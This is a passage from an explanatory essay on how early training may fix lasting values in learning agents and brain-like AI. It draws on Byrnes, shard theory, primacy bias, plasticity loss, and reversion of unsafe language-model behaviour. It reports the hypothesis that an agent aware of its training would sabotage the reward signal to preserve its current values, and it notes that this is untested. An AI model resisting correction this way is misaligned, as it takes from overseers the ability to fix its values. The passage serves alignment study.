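The opposing argument is that the demon can respond only to what the agent does, so if early values steer the agent away from an experience, no reward arrives to correct them. Byrnes expects an agent that understands the demon to sabotage it unless the developers have somehow led the agent to endorse the editing.

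*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Turner and Pope, 2022) presents a related view. It describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that become active in particular situations. A baby rewarded for drinking juice acquires a juice shard, which makes it reach for nearby juice. As the child learns to plan, its shards push it toward different plans, and the plan it follows determines what it experiences next. Early shards therefore influence which shards form later.

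In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes an agent's thinking than as something the agent wants. On this view, a competent agent may have no interest in finding out what else the reward function would have rewarded. Turner applied this idea in a 2022 thought experiment about training an AI to value diamonds. He proposed instilling that value early, in the hope that the AI would preserve it once it understood its own training.

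Byrnes and the shard theorists largely agree that learned desires, not the reward, guide an agent's plans. Byrnes puts more weight on designing the reward function, because the reward function keeps changing those desires for as long as the agent allows it.

Primacy bias is another reason early training can have lasting effects, and it doesn't depend on self-protection or avoidance. The agent with the pole was not trying to preserve anything and sometimes reached the goal, but its network couldn't learn from the rewards.

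### Where the two positions differ

Much of the disagreement depends on which values are being considered. A taste for some food is easy to correct, because the learner eats often and the reward follows at once. There is much less reason to expect correction for a value that matters only in rare or irreversible situations, or one whose violation nobody detects, such as an uncaught lie.

The point at which a learner comes to understand its own training also matters, because it can't deliberately avoid correction before then. Even though a fixed reward function could erase most order effects early in life, the values the learner holds when it gains that understanding could still have a lasting influence.

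No experiment has tested this part of the argument. The agents in the maze and CoinRun studies were not aware that they were in training, so the studies can't show whether a learner that was aware would succeed in preserving its values.

### What carries over

The mechanism by which overlap affects learning carries over to brain-like learners. In linear regression, in animals and in Brown and Young's agents, earlier learning changes what a learner takes from later experience when the two share features. All of these learners adjust shared quantities to reduce an error, and a brain-like learner would too. Persistence through disuse also carries over, because a value that no experience activates produces no error for the learner to correct.

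Ambiguous training seems to be another case where the cause is the same, since in both kinds of learner a correct training signal doesn't determine the goal by itself. Baines and colleagues' language models followed a charter or sought profit depending on earlier documents, as long as the later examples fitted both motives. The CoinRun agent likewise learned one of two goals that both fitted all its experience. But a brain-like learner's goal would depend more on its past rewards and existing concepts than on documents it had read.

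When fine-tuning on harmless material brings back a language model's unsafe answers, the reversion resembles an animal's extinguished fear returning in a new room, but this is only an analogy. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas the fear may return only because the animal's surroundings have changed. Faster relearning of lost behavior occurs in both, but quite different mechanisms could produce these similar results. The rate of reversion in one is therefore not a sound basis for predicting the rate in the other.

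For now, loss of plasticity is also only an analogy. Several kinds of artificial networks lose plasticity, but how much they lose depends on their size, their optimizer and how often they reuse old data. The algorithm for a brain-like learner doesn't exist yet, so no one can measure how much plasticity it would lose.

The findings about particular training stages don't carry over. A brain-like learner has no equivalent of introducing safety data 20% of the way through pretraining, or of running SFT before DPO. Results that depend on a learning rate falling to zero don't apply to a system that keeps learning for life. The direct effect of text about AI on a base model's answers doesn't carry over either, because it relies on the model producing whatever it has learned to predict.
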